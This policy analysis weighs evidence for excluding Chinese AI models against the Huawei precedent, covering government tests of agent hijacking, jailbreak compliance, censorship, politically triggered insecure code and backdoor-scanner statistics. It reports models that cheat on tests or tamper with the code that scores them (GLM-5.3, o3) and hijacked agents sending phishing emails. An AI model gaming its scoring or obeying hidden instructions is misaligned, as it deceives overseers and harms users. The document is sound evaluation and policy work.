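The gap in security was larger. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 37 percent for DeepSeek and 4 percent for the American models on one task, stealing login codes.

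CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI next evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, and found that its censorship depended heavily on language. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, roughly as many as R1-0528. It agreed with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking was only slightly more capable than DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, both scored 40 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

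CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public. On one of the non-public benchmarks, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. But the cost comparison had reversed since 2025. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

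Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Against a system that keeps generating new attacks, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. CAISI used different hijacking tests on DeepSeek's models in 2025, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that DeepSeek's weakness is not inherent to Chinese models.

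GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Its overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. For cyber skills, the British government's AI Security Institute similarly put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

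The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and gives GLM-5.2 24 percent. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 on the same test two weeks earlier, so small differences mean little. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

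The table lists what CAISI reported for each group of models.

| Model | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Political narratives | Capability | Cost | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
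| Kimi K3 | No | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No | No |

The last column is surprising because looking for backdoors is part of CAISI's job. The government has since renamed the body, and according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The body may have done such work with the intelligence agencies without publishing it, but nobody can cite its published results as evidence for or against a backdoor in a Chinese model.

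### GLM-5.3 and the House report's fifth finding

The House report's fifth finding, on growing risks, is based partly on an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released on 14 August 2026, according to NIST. An American developer, which the House Committee on Homeland Security did not name, rated the model's skill at building cyberattacks as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees added that NIST had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

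Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large advance, but they do not clearly agree that it matches the best American models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, a security research firm, ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. These results can all be true because writing an attack for one known flaw is a narrower task than getting through a whole network.

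A model's hacking skill does not fit any of the four kinds of finding, but it makes weak safeguards more dangerous to other people.

Irregular also found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions, which matters more to a company that uses the model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it broke the rules to get results. This looks like an unintended flaw that American models share. In June 2025 METR, an American evaluation group, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the code that scored its work.

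The committees also cited research on politically sensitive prompts and insecure code. The best-known study of this kind is about DeepSeek-R1.

### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company tested whether irrelevant details about the user changed the quality of a model's code:

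1. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography.
2. They added a phrase to the model's instructions that said who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions, including one with no added phrase.
3. They ran every task with every version five times, which made 30,250 prompts for each model.
4. Another AI model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also scored, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

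DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt contained no added phrase. One Western competitor did so 16 percent of the time, according to Cyber Daily. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

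CrowdStrike's figure of almost 50 percent is a relative increase. The rate rose by about 8 percentage points, or 43 percent of the baseline, and nearly three-quarters of the answers in the Tibet case were still acceptable.

The figure is also less certain than the total of 30,250 prompts suggests, because each version had only 50 tasks with five attempts each. The 27.2 percent rate therefore means 68 vulnerable answers out of 250. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, the 95 percent range for the increase is about 1 to 16 percentage points, and probably wider because attempts at the same task tend to fail together. About six of the 120 comparisons would also pass the usual significance test by chance, so CrowdStrike's case depends on related political topics also raising the rate. CrowdStrike does not publish the rate for every version or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

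In further tests by CrowdStrike, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 produced a detailed plan in its written reasoning, described the group as "sensitive", and then gave a one-line refusal. The researchers ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

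CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur group. Every attempt had severe flaws. One site had an administrator's page that anyone could open. Websites for a football fan club also had some flaws, but CrowdStrike judged them much less severe.

### Why politics might affect code

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes how it acts elsewhere. In the best-known example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. R1's insecure code may instead be a side effect of training it to follow the party's line, as Chinese rules require. That training may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and it might then behave badly when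 they appear. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the question.

A simpler possibility is that R1 has learned to refuse certain users and sometimes only half refuses. This is plausible because in the Falun Gong tests the model often seemed to hesitate between helping and declining. Unusual wording might also lead to worse code, whatever the politics. The researchers could have checked this by naming uncontroversial places that are mentioned just as rarely, such as Greenland. They did test requests for code for the Islamic State, which could show whether R1 writes worse code for any group it treats as dangerous, but they do not report that result.

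The scoring may also have contributed to the difference. Code for a Uyghur website may mention Uyghurs, and an AI judge that scored such code more harshly would produce a difference between versions even if the code was no worse. Random errors by the judge would instead tend to hide a difference.

Sabotage remains possible, but it would have been clumsy. An attacker gains little from a trigger that raises the rate of assorted flaws from 19 to 27 percent, because he cannot know which flaw a particular victim will have. He could easily pass the result off as an accident, though.

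### The nearest follow-up

The closest study to a replication came from Booz Allen (2026), a consulting firm that works mainly for the US government. It compared Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It varied who the user appeared to be, including developers working for Chinese and American government agencies. The study covered more than 2,800 trials and about 450,000 lines of code, according to SIMIS's *What's in America's Code* (2026). Repetition matters because a single answer is only "one sample from the distribution", according to a technical appendix in Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code*.

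Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes a test in which four Chinese models and Claude built an internal administration page, first for an ordinary user and then for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's code had about 130 percent more vulnerabilities in the government version. MiniMax and DeepSeek showed smaller increases, while Claude's code became more secure. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below Claude's. All four Chinese models also refused some tasks on topics sensitive to Beijing, at rates between 8 and 80 percent.

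These results support CrowdStrike's general point that a user's apparent identity can affect code security, but they do not replicate its finding, because Booz Allen tested different models and the main effect came from a different cue. Chinese censors do not suppress discussion of US government agencies, so political training is a weaker explanation for this result than for the Tibet result. That makes the Qwen figure the most worrying in the public record. But a count of vulnerabilities can rise just because a model writes a longer program for a government client. Someone would need to repeat the test with other governments and compare flaws per line before concluding that the effect is intentional. Booz Allen accepts that its evidence does not show backdoors.

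### American and European models on similar tests

Weak safeguards are common in open-weight models from any country. In January 2025, Cisco tried an automated jailbreak on several models with 50 harmful prompts. It succeeded 100 percent of the time on DeepSeek-R1, 96 percent on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86 percent on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26 percent on OpenAI's o1-preview. In November 2025, Cisco tested eight open-weight models with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. These succeeded most often on Mistral Large 2, a French model, at about 93 percent. CAISI's reports compare the Chinese models only with American ones.

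Models from other countries also show political slant, though the state has less to do with it. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's result alongside the bias of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A developer anywhere can train its own views into a model, but in China the law requires political slant.

### Sorting the findings

| Finding | Model | Kind | Comparison |
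|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Weak safeguards | American models in the same test: 8% |
| Does not refuse to develop cyberattacks | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Weak safeguards | None for Kimi K3; closed American models add filters that GLM-5.2 lacked |
| Agrees with 26% of party talking points in Chinese | Kimi K2 Thinking | Censorship | The same model in English: 7% |
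| Refuses 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong | DeepSeek-R1 | Censorship | Western models almost never refuse |
| Obeys instructions hidden in an agent's material | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Unintended vulnerability | 12 times more likely than leading American models |
| Ignores instructions during tests | GLM-5.3 | Unintended vulnerability | OpenAI's o3 also broke rules |
| Writes less secure code for Tibet and Uyghurs | DeepSeek-R1 | Probably unintended vulnerability | No published rates for Western models with the same phrases |
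| Writes less secure code for the US government | Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Unintended vulnerability or backdoor; cause unknown | Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code |

No finding in the table combines a hidden behaviour with evidence that someone planted it. The refusals to help Falun Gong come close to the definition of a backdoor, because they have a trigger and the developer probably trained them in on purpose. But the user can see the refusal, and Chinese rules on political content are public. The insecure code is hidden from the user, but nobody has shown that it is deliberate.

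That evidence could be secret. The House report has a classified annex, and a government that had found a backdoor might want to keep watching it. Outsiders cannot assess secret evidence, and the public case for exclusion rests on the findings in the table.

### Weak points in the tests

Most of the testers have an interest in the outcome. CAISI's duties include working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards". When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which makes its findings against them more believable.

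Booz Allen's conclusions fit its data less well. In *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, it says that the Chinese models it tested failed to show trustworthy behaviour and that the government should ban them. One of those models, Kimi K2.5, wrote the most secure code of any model tested. Kimi's refusals might justify some distrust, but its vulnerability score does not. The American developer that compared Zhipu's model with Mythos Preview competes with Zhipu.

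A test result also applies only to the version tested. CrowdStrike published its study ten months after R1 came out, when DeepSeek had already released newer models. Its finding is a good reason for a buyer to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not a substitute for doing so. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so using an American base model did not prevent the problem.

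Results for downloaded weights may not hold for the developer's hosted service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Zhipu's service might behave differently, especially on security and safeguards. A provider can add filters that make a model safer, more censored, or both. Conversely, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) alleges that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, but this concerns only the hosted service.

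When CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models, it left the American models' extra filters on and added none to GLM-5.2. This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between a hosted Claude and its own copy of GLM-5.2, because those are the products it would get. It is a less fair way to judge the developers, because much of the difference may come from the filters. A fairer test of the developers would compare GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model, or use the same filter on the Chinese and American models.

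## Deciding how much evidence is enough

No published test shows that a Chinese developer has sabotaged a model, so a government that wants to exclude Chinese models must decide whether weaker evidence is enough. Governments faced the same decision over Huawei and ZTE, when they had a few documents, many claims from unnamed officials, and intelligence that they kept secret.

### The public record against Huawei and ZTE

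| Claim | Who made it, and when | Reply | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese state could use both companies to spy | House intelligence committee, October 2012 | Huawei called it rumour; ZTE said any company operating in China would fail the test | Documented as a risk; no sabotage shown in public |
| Huawei equipment had hidden access to Vodafone's Italian network | Bloomberg, April 2019, from Vodafone's documents | Huawei denied hiding backdoors; Vodafone found no unauthorised access | Flaws documented and repaired; no evidence of intent |
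| Huawei can secretly enter networks through wiretap systems | US officials, February 2020 | Huawei said it had never done so and could not | Evidence classified; no public demonstration |
| Chinese spies used a Huawei update to tap an Australian carrier in 2012 | Bloomberg, December 2021, mostly from unnamed former officials | Huawei said nobody had produced tangible evidence; two carriers said they knew of no such attack | Unproven in public; underlying intelligence classified |

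The House committee's main concern in 2012 was that Chinese intelligence had the opportunity to tamper with equipment. In the passages that Bloomberg quotes, the committee argued that this could happen at any stage from design to maintenance. Spies would only have to recruit technicians or managers, and the company might never know. The committee also complained that both companies had held back information about their ties to the state. It did not try to examine all their products for flaws, and it put further material in a classified annex. UTS (2022), a sceptical review from the University of Technology Sydney, traces a series of increasingly severe sanctions back to the committee's report.

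ZTE replied that the committee had looked at where suppliers were based and not at how secure their equipment was, according to Converge Digest. ZTE added that the committee had left out Western vendors and their Chinese manufacturing partners, which supplied most of the equipment in American networks. This point is fair for tampering in a factory but weaker for software updates, which a Western vendor can write and approve outside China.

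The Vodafone case is the best documented. Security briefings from 2009 and 2011 described hidden backdoors that could have given Huawei access to a fixed-line network serving millions of Italian homes and businesses, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by TechCentral. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei assured Vodafone in 2011 that it had fixed the flaws in its home routers, but that further tests found them still there. Vodafone said, according to Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*, that the access came from Telnet, an old protocol many manufacturers use to diagnose faults remotely, and that nobody could have used it to reach the equipment from the internet.

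Vodafone had some reason to play the matter down, because it was still buying from Huawei and had warned that a ban would delay 5G. But its account is plausible, since security engineers may call any unwanted remote login a backdoor, whatever its purpose. The documents show that the equipment had a vulnerability but contain no sign that anyone meant to use it for spying.

The wiretap claim concerns an interface that every phone network needs so that its operator can carry out court-ordered surveillance. In February 2020, US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei had been able to use this interface without the operator's knowledge for more than a decade. According to Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*, Washington had previously argued that it did not need to produce hard evidence, but late in 2019 it gave the details to allies, apparently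 including Britain and Germany. It did not publish them. The officials declined to say whether they had ever seen Huawei use the access, as The Register's *Uncle Sam* (2020) pointed out. Huawei answered that operators' own vetted staff control the interface, on protected premises, and that it could not get past them undetected.

A Huawei official had also told the newspaper that entering a network without permission was "extremely implausible and would be discovered immediately". Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, treats this as an admission that such access is possible. That is a lot to infer from one sentence, and such access would be equally possible for any manufacturer whose engineers maintain equipment remotely.

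The Australian claim is the most serious, because it describes an attack that took place. Nearly two dozen former officials confirmed to Bloomberg that they had been briefed on it, and seven described the evidence in detail. They said a Huawei update installed code that copied everything passing through the equipment, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. Investigators recovered only fragments of the code and reconstructed the attack from other sources, including informants and intercepted conversations. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had people among the Huawei technicians who maintained the network. Six of the officials said American agencies had found a similar attack in the United States. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew.

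The story is less well confirmed than the number of witnesses suggests. They all heard it in briefings that began with the same few agencies, so they can confirm what the agencies believed but can't independently confirm that the attack happened. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, confirmed it under her own name, but she too had learned of it from others. Optus, the carrier that two sources named as the victim, said it knew of no such incident. Huawei called the article "an impressive act of journalistic contortionism", according to Global Times. Still, the agencies would probably have kept a real attack secret, so the lack of public proof is only weak evidence against the story.

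Other governments looked for proof against Huawei and reported finding none. In December 2018 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) told operators that it had "currently no reliable findings" against the company, according to Capacity Media's *No reliable evidence against Huawei says German government security unit*. The BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, said in an interview reported by Taipei Times (2018), "For such serious decisions like a ban, you need proof." France's cybersecurity chief said in January 2020 that there was no "smoking gun" in Europe. Schönbohm spoke a year before the American briefings, so his statement is poor evidence of what German officials know now.

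Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe an NSA operation that broke into Huawei's corporate network and monitored employees' e-mail, looking for links to the Chinese military. Huawei says that nobody ever presented evidence of such links. This counts a little in its favour, but the leaked documents end in 2013, and the NSA would not necessarily publish what it found.

### The argument for acting without proof

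Malcolm Turnbull, whose government excluded Huawei from Australia's 5G networks, wrote in his memoir that the ban reflected "not the identification of a smoking gun, but a loaded one". He later said that he had deliberately avoided commenting on whether Australia had evidence of wrongdoing. The argument behind his phrase has three premises:

1. **Capability.** The supplier could harm the network. Keith Krach, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that Huawei had no need of a backdoor because software updates were a front door "open every day". Huawei's security chief called this a fantasy, since operators decide when to install an update.
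2. **Compulsion.** The home state could make the supplier, or some of its staff, use that capability. Rühlig (2025), in *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe Revisited*, adds to the argument from Chinese law that the Communist Party can steer private firms through subsidies and party cells. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state support over 25 years.
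3. **Damage.** An attack could do so much harm that even a small chance of it is unacceptable. The damage includes blackmail, because a network needs its supplier's maintenance for years after the purchase.

None of these premises requires the supplier to have done anything wrong. GPPi's *Germany Is Soft on Chinese Spying* (2018) used the second and third in a direct reply to Schönbohm. It argued that the party could order Huawei to help with espionage or shut down a network, so Germany should ban high-risk Chinese suppliers.

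A simple inequality shows what the argument needs. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a serious attack if the supplier stays, *p*₀ the chance if the government excludes it, *D* the damage and *C* the cost of exclusion. Exclusion is worth its cost if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D* > *C*

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attack would cost $50 billion and exclusion $2 billion. Exclusion would then save money on average if it lowered the chance of an attack by more than 4 percentage points. Nobody has measured the chance of an attack with and without exclusion for any real network, so two governments can accept all three premises and still disagree about a ban.

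Demanding proof first is also risky. A state that was saving an attack for a war would leave no evidence in peacetime, and by the time proof arrived, the equipment would be on thousands of masts. Precaution makes most sense when a government cannot correct a mistake quickly. Allowing Huawei's equipment also looked unattractive for Australia, which would have had to deal with more than 300 separate risks to use it safely, according to an intelligence assessment reported by the *Sydney Morning Herald*.

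Germany's cybersecurity agency had asked for proof, but the country has since moved towards precaution without announcing any new finding against Huawei. Rühlig considers the country's 2024 agreement with operators largely symbolic, because he expects Chinese components to still make up about 60 percent of the German radio access network until at least 2028. According to the German news item *5G* (2026), the interior ministry was preparing tighter limits in November 2026 because of what it called a historic change in the security situation.

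### Whether a supplier could ever clear itself

ZTE made the main objection in 2012, when it said that the committee's standard would apply to any company operating in China. A supplier judged this way cannot produce evidence in its own defence, because if inspectors find nothing, the backdoor may be well hidden, and if years pass without an attack, Beijing may be waiting. BT reported no security breach in more than ten years of working with Huawei, and the British inspectors' many findings did not include state interference. Someone who would have treated bad results as evidence against Huawei should accept these as some evidence in its favour. They make routine spying through the equipment less likely, but they are only weak evidence against an attack held back for a crisis.

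The objection succeeds against any government that presents exclusion as a finding of guilt, but it is weaker against a rule based on the supplier's position. A judge steps aside from her brother's trial even if nobody thinks she is dishonest, and proving that she is fair would not change that. Michael Wessel, a member of a congressional commission on China, compared Huawei to a locksmith who becomes "a person of interest" after a rash of silent burglaries in the homes where he has fitted locks. His comparison blurs guilt and position, because the burglaries are evidence about the locksmith's conduct, while his access would be a reason for care even without them.

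A rule about position still has to meet two conditions, or it becomes a ban on a nationality. The government should apply it to every supplier in the same position, including a Western company to the extent that its Chinese staff can alter the product. The government should also state what change would alter the result, because if no change could, it is not assessing the supplier's access. A company cannot replace its government, but it can give up some of its access, for example by letting an independent firm maintain the equipment and test every update.

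### Salt Typhoon and the limits of exclusion

In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had broken into the country's phone networks. The hackers breached at least nine large carriers and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). They targeted the communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance and reached the systems that carriers use to handle wiretap requests. The largest American carriers had mostly kept Huawei out of their networks for years.

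The Salt Typhoon hackers needed no help from a Chinese manufacturer. Route Fifty's *Salt Typhoon hackers exploited stolen credentials and a 7-year-old software flaw* (2025) reports that they got in through stolen logins and an old flaw in Cisco equipment. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from twelve other countries joined, covers a group of intrusions that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The agencies had seen the hackers exploit only publicly known flaws, and those listed in the advisory were all in devices from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The agencies warned that they still knew too little about how the hackers first got in, so the list may be incomplete.

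Five years after US officials began pressing allies to exclude Huawei, Chinese hackers reached American wiretap systems through American equipment. In the inequality above, this raises *p*₀, the chance of an attack after exclusion, which lowers the benefit of excluding any supplier. But the Salt Typhoon attack also supports part of the case for exclusion. Compared with the 2012 report, it is far better evidence that Chinese intelligence wants this access and of how much damage the access can do. A carrier with both unpatched Cisco routers and a supplier under Beijing's control would have given the hackers two ways in.

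Investigators have found one possible but weak connection between the Salt Typhoon hackers and Chinese companies inside the United States. Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reports that a House committee examined internet routing data from four days in September 2024. China Mobile's international network appeared at least 192 times in routes to servers linked to Salt Typhoon. The committee accepted that this does not definitively tie the company to the hackers, since a large carrier passes on traffic for many unrelated parties. China Mobile is also a carrier, not a manufacturer, so excluding Huawei's equipment would not have affected this finding.

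Other measures might have done more. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, but the agency withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old signalling protocol that the hackers used for reconnaissance but not to get in, according to two former officials. T-Mobile's experience is better evidence for vigilance. The company largely escaped a wide breach because its security team detected the hackers early. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how four T-Mobile staff finally cut the cable of a compromised machine.

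As with 5G, excluding a supplier of AI models leaves other security risks in place. A company that replaces Qwen with an American model still has to protect its passwords and check the documents that its agents read. Outsiders can tamper with American models as well as Chinese ones. A rule against Chinese developers could even do harm if managers stopped testing models because the supplier was approved.

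### Proof and precaution applied to AI models

Under Schönbohm's standard, a government could not exclude a Chinese model over a suspected backdoor, because nobody has publicly shown that any Chinese model contains one. It could exclude a model for a flaw that testers have measured, such as obeying hidden instructions when used as an agent, but it would then have to exclude American models with the same flaw.

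The precautionary standard leads to different conclusions for hosted models and downloaded weights. The first two premises hold about as well for a hosted model as they did for Huawei, but for downloaded weights they apply only to what the developer did before release. The third premise depends entirely on how the model is used. A model that drafts replies to hotel guests can do limited harm, while one that writes software for a power grid could do a great deal.

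Many models cost little to replace, which makes excluding them cheaper and favours acting early. But a company that could switch within days of a warning also loses less by waiting for evidence. Waiting is most dangerous when the harm would outlast the model. If a coding model has been inserting flaws for a year, removing it leaves the flawed code in place, and someone has to find and repair it.

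Governments may also be able to publish better evidence about AI models than they did about Huawei. The code in the Australian case reportedly erased itself, and the agencies relied on informants whom they could not expose. A downloaded model is a fixed file, so an agency that finds a backdoor can publish the file's hash and the trigger, and laboratories in other countries can run the same test without learning about the agency's sources. The agency may have good reasons to delay, since publication would also tell criminals how to use the trigger, but it could first show the evidence privately to a few independent laboratories. Secrecy is therefore harder to justify for downloaded models than it was for telecom equipment. It is more reasonable for a hosted model, because the provider may have changed the model before anyone can repeat the test.

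### What a positive scan is worth

Suppose a government scans 10,000 models for backdoors. Assume that 1 percent have one, and that the scanner detects 90 percent of backdoors and falsely flags 2 percent of clean models. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, so these numbers only illustrate the method.

1. Of the 100 backdoored models, the scanner flags 90 and misses 10.
2. Of the 9,900 clean models, it flags 198 and passes 9,702.
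3. It flags 288 models in total, and 90 of them have a backdoor, so a positive result is right about 31 percent of the time.
4. It passes 9,712 models, and 10 of them have a backdoor, or about one in 970.

The general formula, with *b* for the share of backdoored models, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, is

P(backdoor | positive scan) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

More than two-thirds of the alarms from a scanner that seems accurate are false, because clean models are much more common than backdoored ones. This share changes a lot with the assumptions.

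| Models with a backdoor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a positive scan is right | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 31% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 4% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 90% | 2% | 83% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 4% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 5% | 0.92% |

How officials interpret a scanner's alarm depends as much on how common they already think backdoors are as on the scanner itself. An official who thinks one Chinese model in ten has a backdoor will treat an alarm as near-confirmation, while one who thinks it is one in a thousand will assume the alarm is a mistake. Both can be reasoning correctly, because they started with different views of the supplier, and the scan cannot settle that disagreement.

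Reducing false alarms helps most when backdoors are rare. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, nine in ten alarms would be correct, but nobody has tested a scanner on nearly enough clean models to establish such a rate. The test of Microsoft's scanner was too small to rule out a rate of 20 percent, at which only one alarm in 23 would be correct.

A second scan can also help. If another scanner has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first scanner's, a second positive result raises the chance of a backdoor from 31 to 95 percent. But the errors may not be independent. An accidental shortcut that behaves like a trigger could cause false positives in both scanners, and running the same scanner twice might add no information.

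The last column shows the effect of a clean scan. In the first row, it reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, which is a real gain for a company choosing a model. In the last row, the chance hardly changes. That row is closer to the case that worries governments, because a state could run the public scanners on its own model and adjust the backdoor until they missed it. A clean scan is therefore very weak evidence against a skilled attacker, though it is useful against a careless one. If an official already distrusts a developer and puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 percent, a clean result from a scanner with a 10 percent detection rate lowers that chance only to 9.3 percent.

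### A graded scale of evidence

An alarm with a 31 percent chance of being right is a good reason to stop using a model in a hospital while someone investigates, but a poor reason to accuse its developer of sabotage. A government can therefore require stronger evidence for stronger measures. The scale below is this report's proposal, and no government has adopted it.

| Grade | What is known | Tests needed | Proportionate measure |
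|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ownership alone | The developer's owners, home state or conduct give grounds for distrust; nobody has found anything in the model | A check of the company and the laws it must obey | Keep sensitive data off its hosted service; keep its weights out of uses where one failure would be catastrophic; test them before other important uses |
| 2. Unexplained behaviour | A scanner raises an alarm, or the model behaves worse when a certain cue appears | Fresh samples; harmless cues that are equally rare; a second method; an allowance for the number of comparisons | Suspend the affected use, ask the developer to explain, and pay for an independent repeat |
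| 3. Reproduced backdoor | Separate laboratories set off the same hidden behaviour, and there is evidence that somebody planted it | The same file, confirmed by hash; success rates with and without the trigger; recovered training examples or other signs of design | Withdraw that release and models built on it; publish the hash and, when safe, the trigger |
| 4. Attributed to the developer | The developer, or staff acting with its approval, planted it | The developer's original release; checks that rule out poisoned web data, outside suppliers and intruders; training records or witnesses | Exclude all the developer's models |
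| 5. Attributed to a state | A state ordered the backdoor or planted it through the developer's staff | Orders, payments, messages or testimony, which independent reviewers with clearance have examined | Exclude the developer's models if it cooperated or cannot secure its releases; restrict other developers that the state could use in the same way |

Moving from grade 3 to grade 4 is hard because a backdoor in the developer's own release could have come from a few hundred poisoned documents that the developer collected by accident. Similarly, investigators of the reported Australian attack blamed Chinese intelligence, which they said had infiltrated Huawei's technicians, but nobody showed that Huawei's management took part. An operator needs protection either way, but tighter controls are a remedy only if the company failed to notice the spies among its staff. If it worked with them, there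 is no longer a basis for trusting it.

No public evidence puts a Chinese model above grade 2. CrowdStrike's result for DeepSeek-R1 and Booz Allen's for Qwen3-Coder are grade 2 because each model wrote worse code when given a cue, but nobody has yet explained or independently reproduced the effect. A federal office needs only grade 1 evidence to bar DeepSeek's hosted service. It would need stronger evidence than anyone has published to bar a copy of the weights that summarises public documents on an American server, unless the government argues that a simple rule is easier to enforce.

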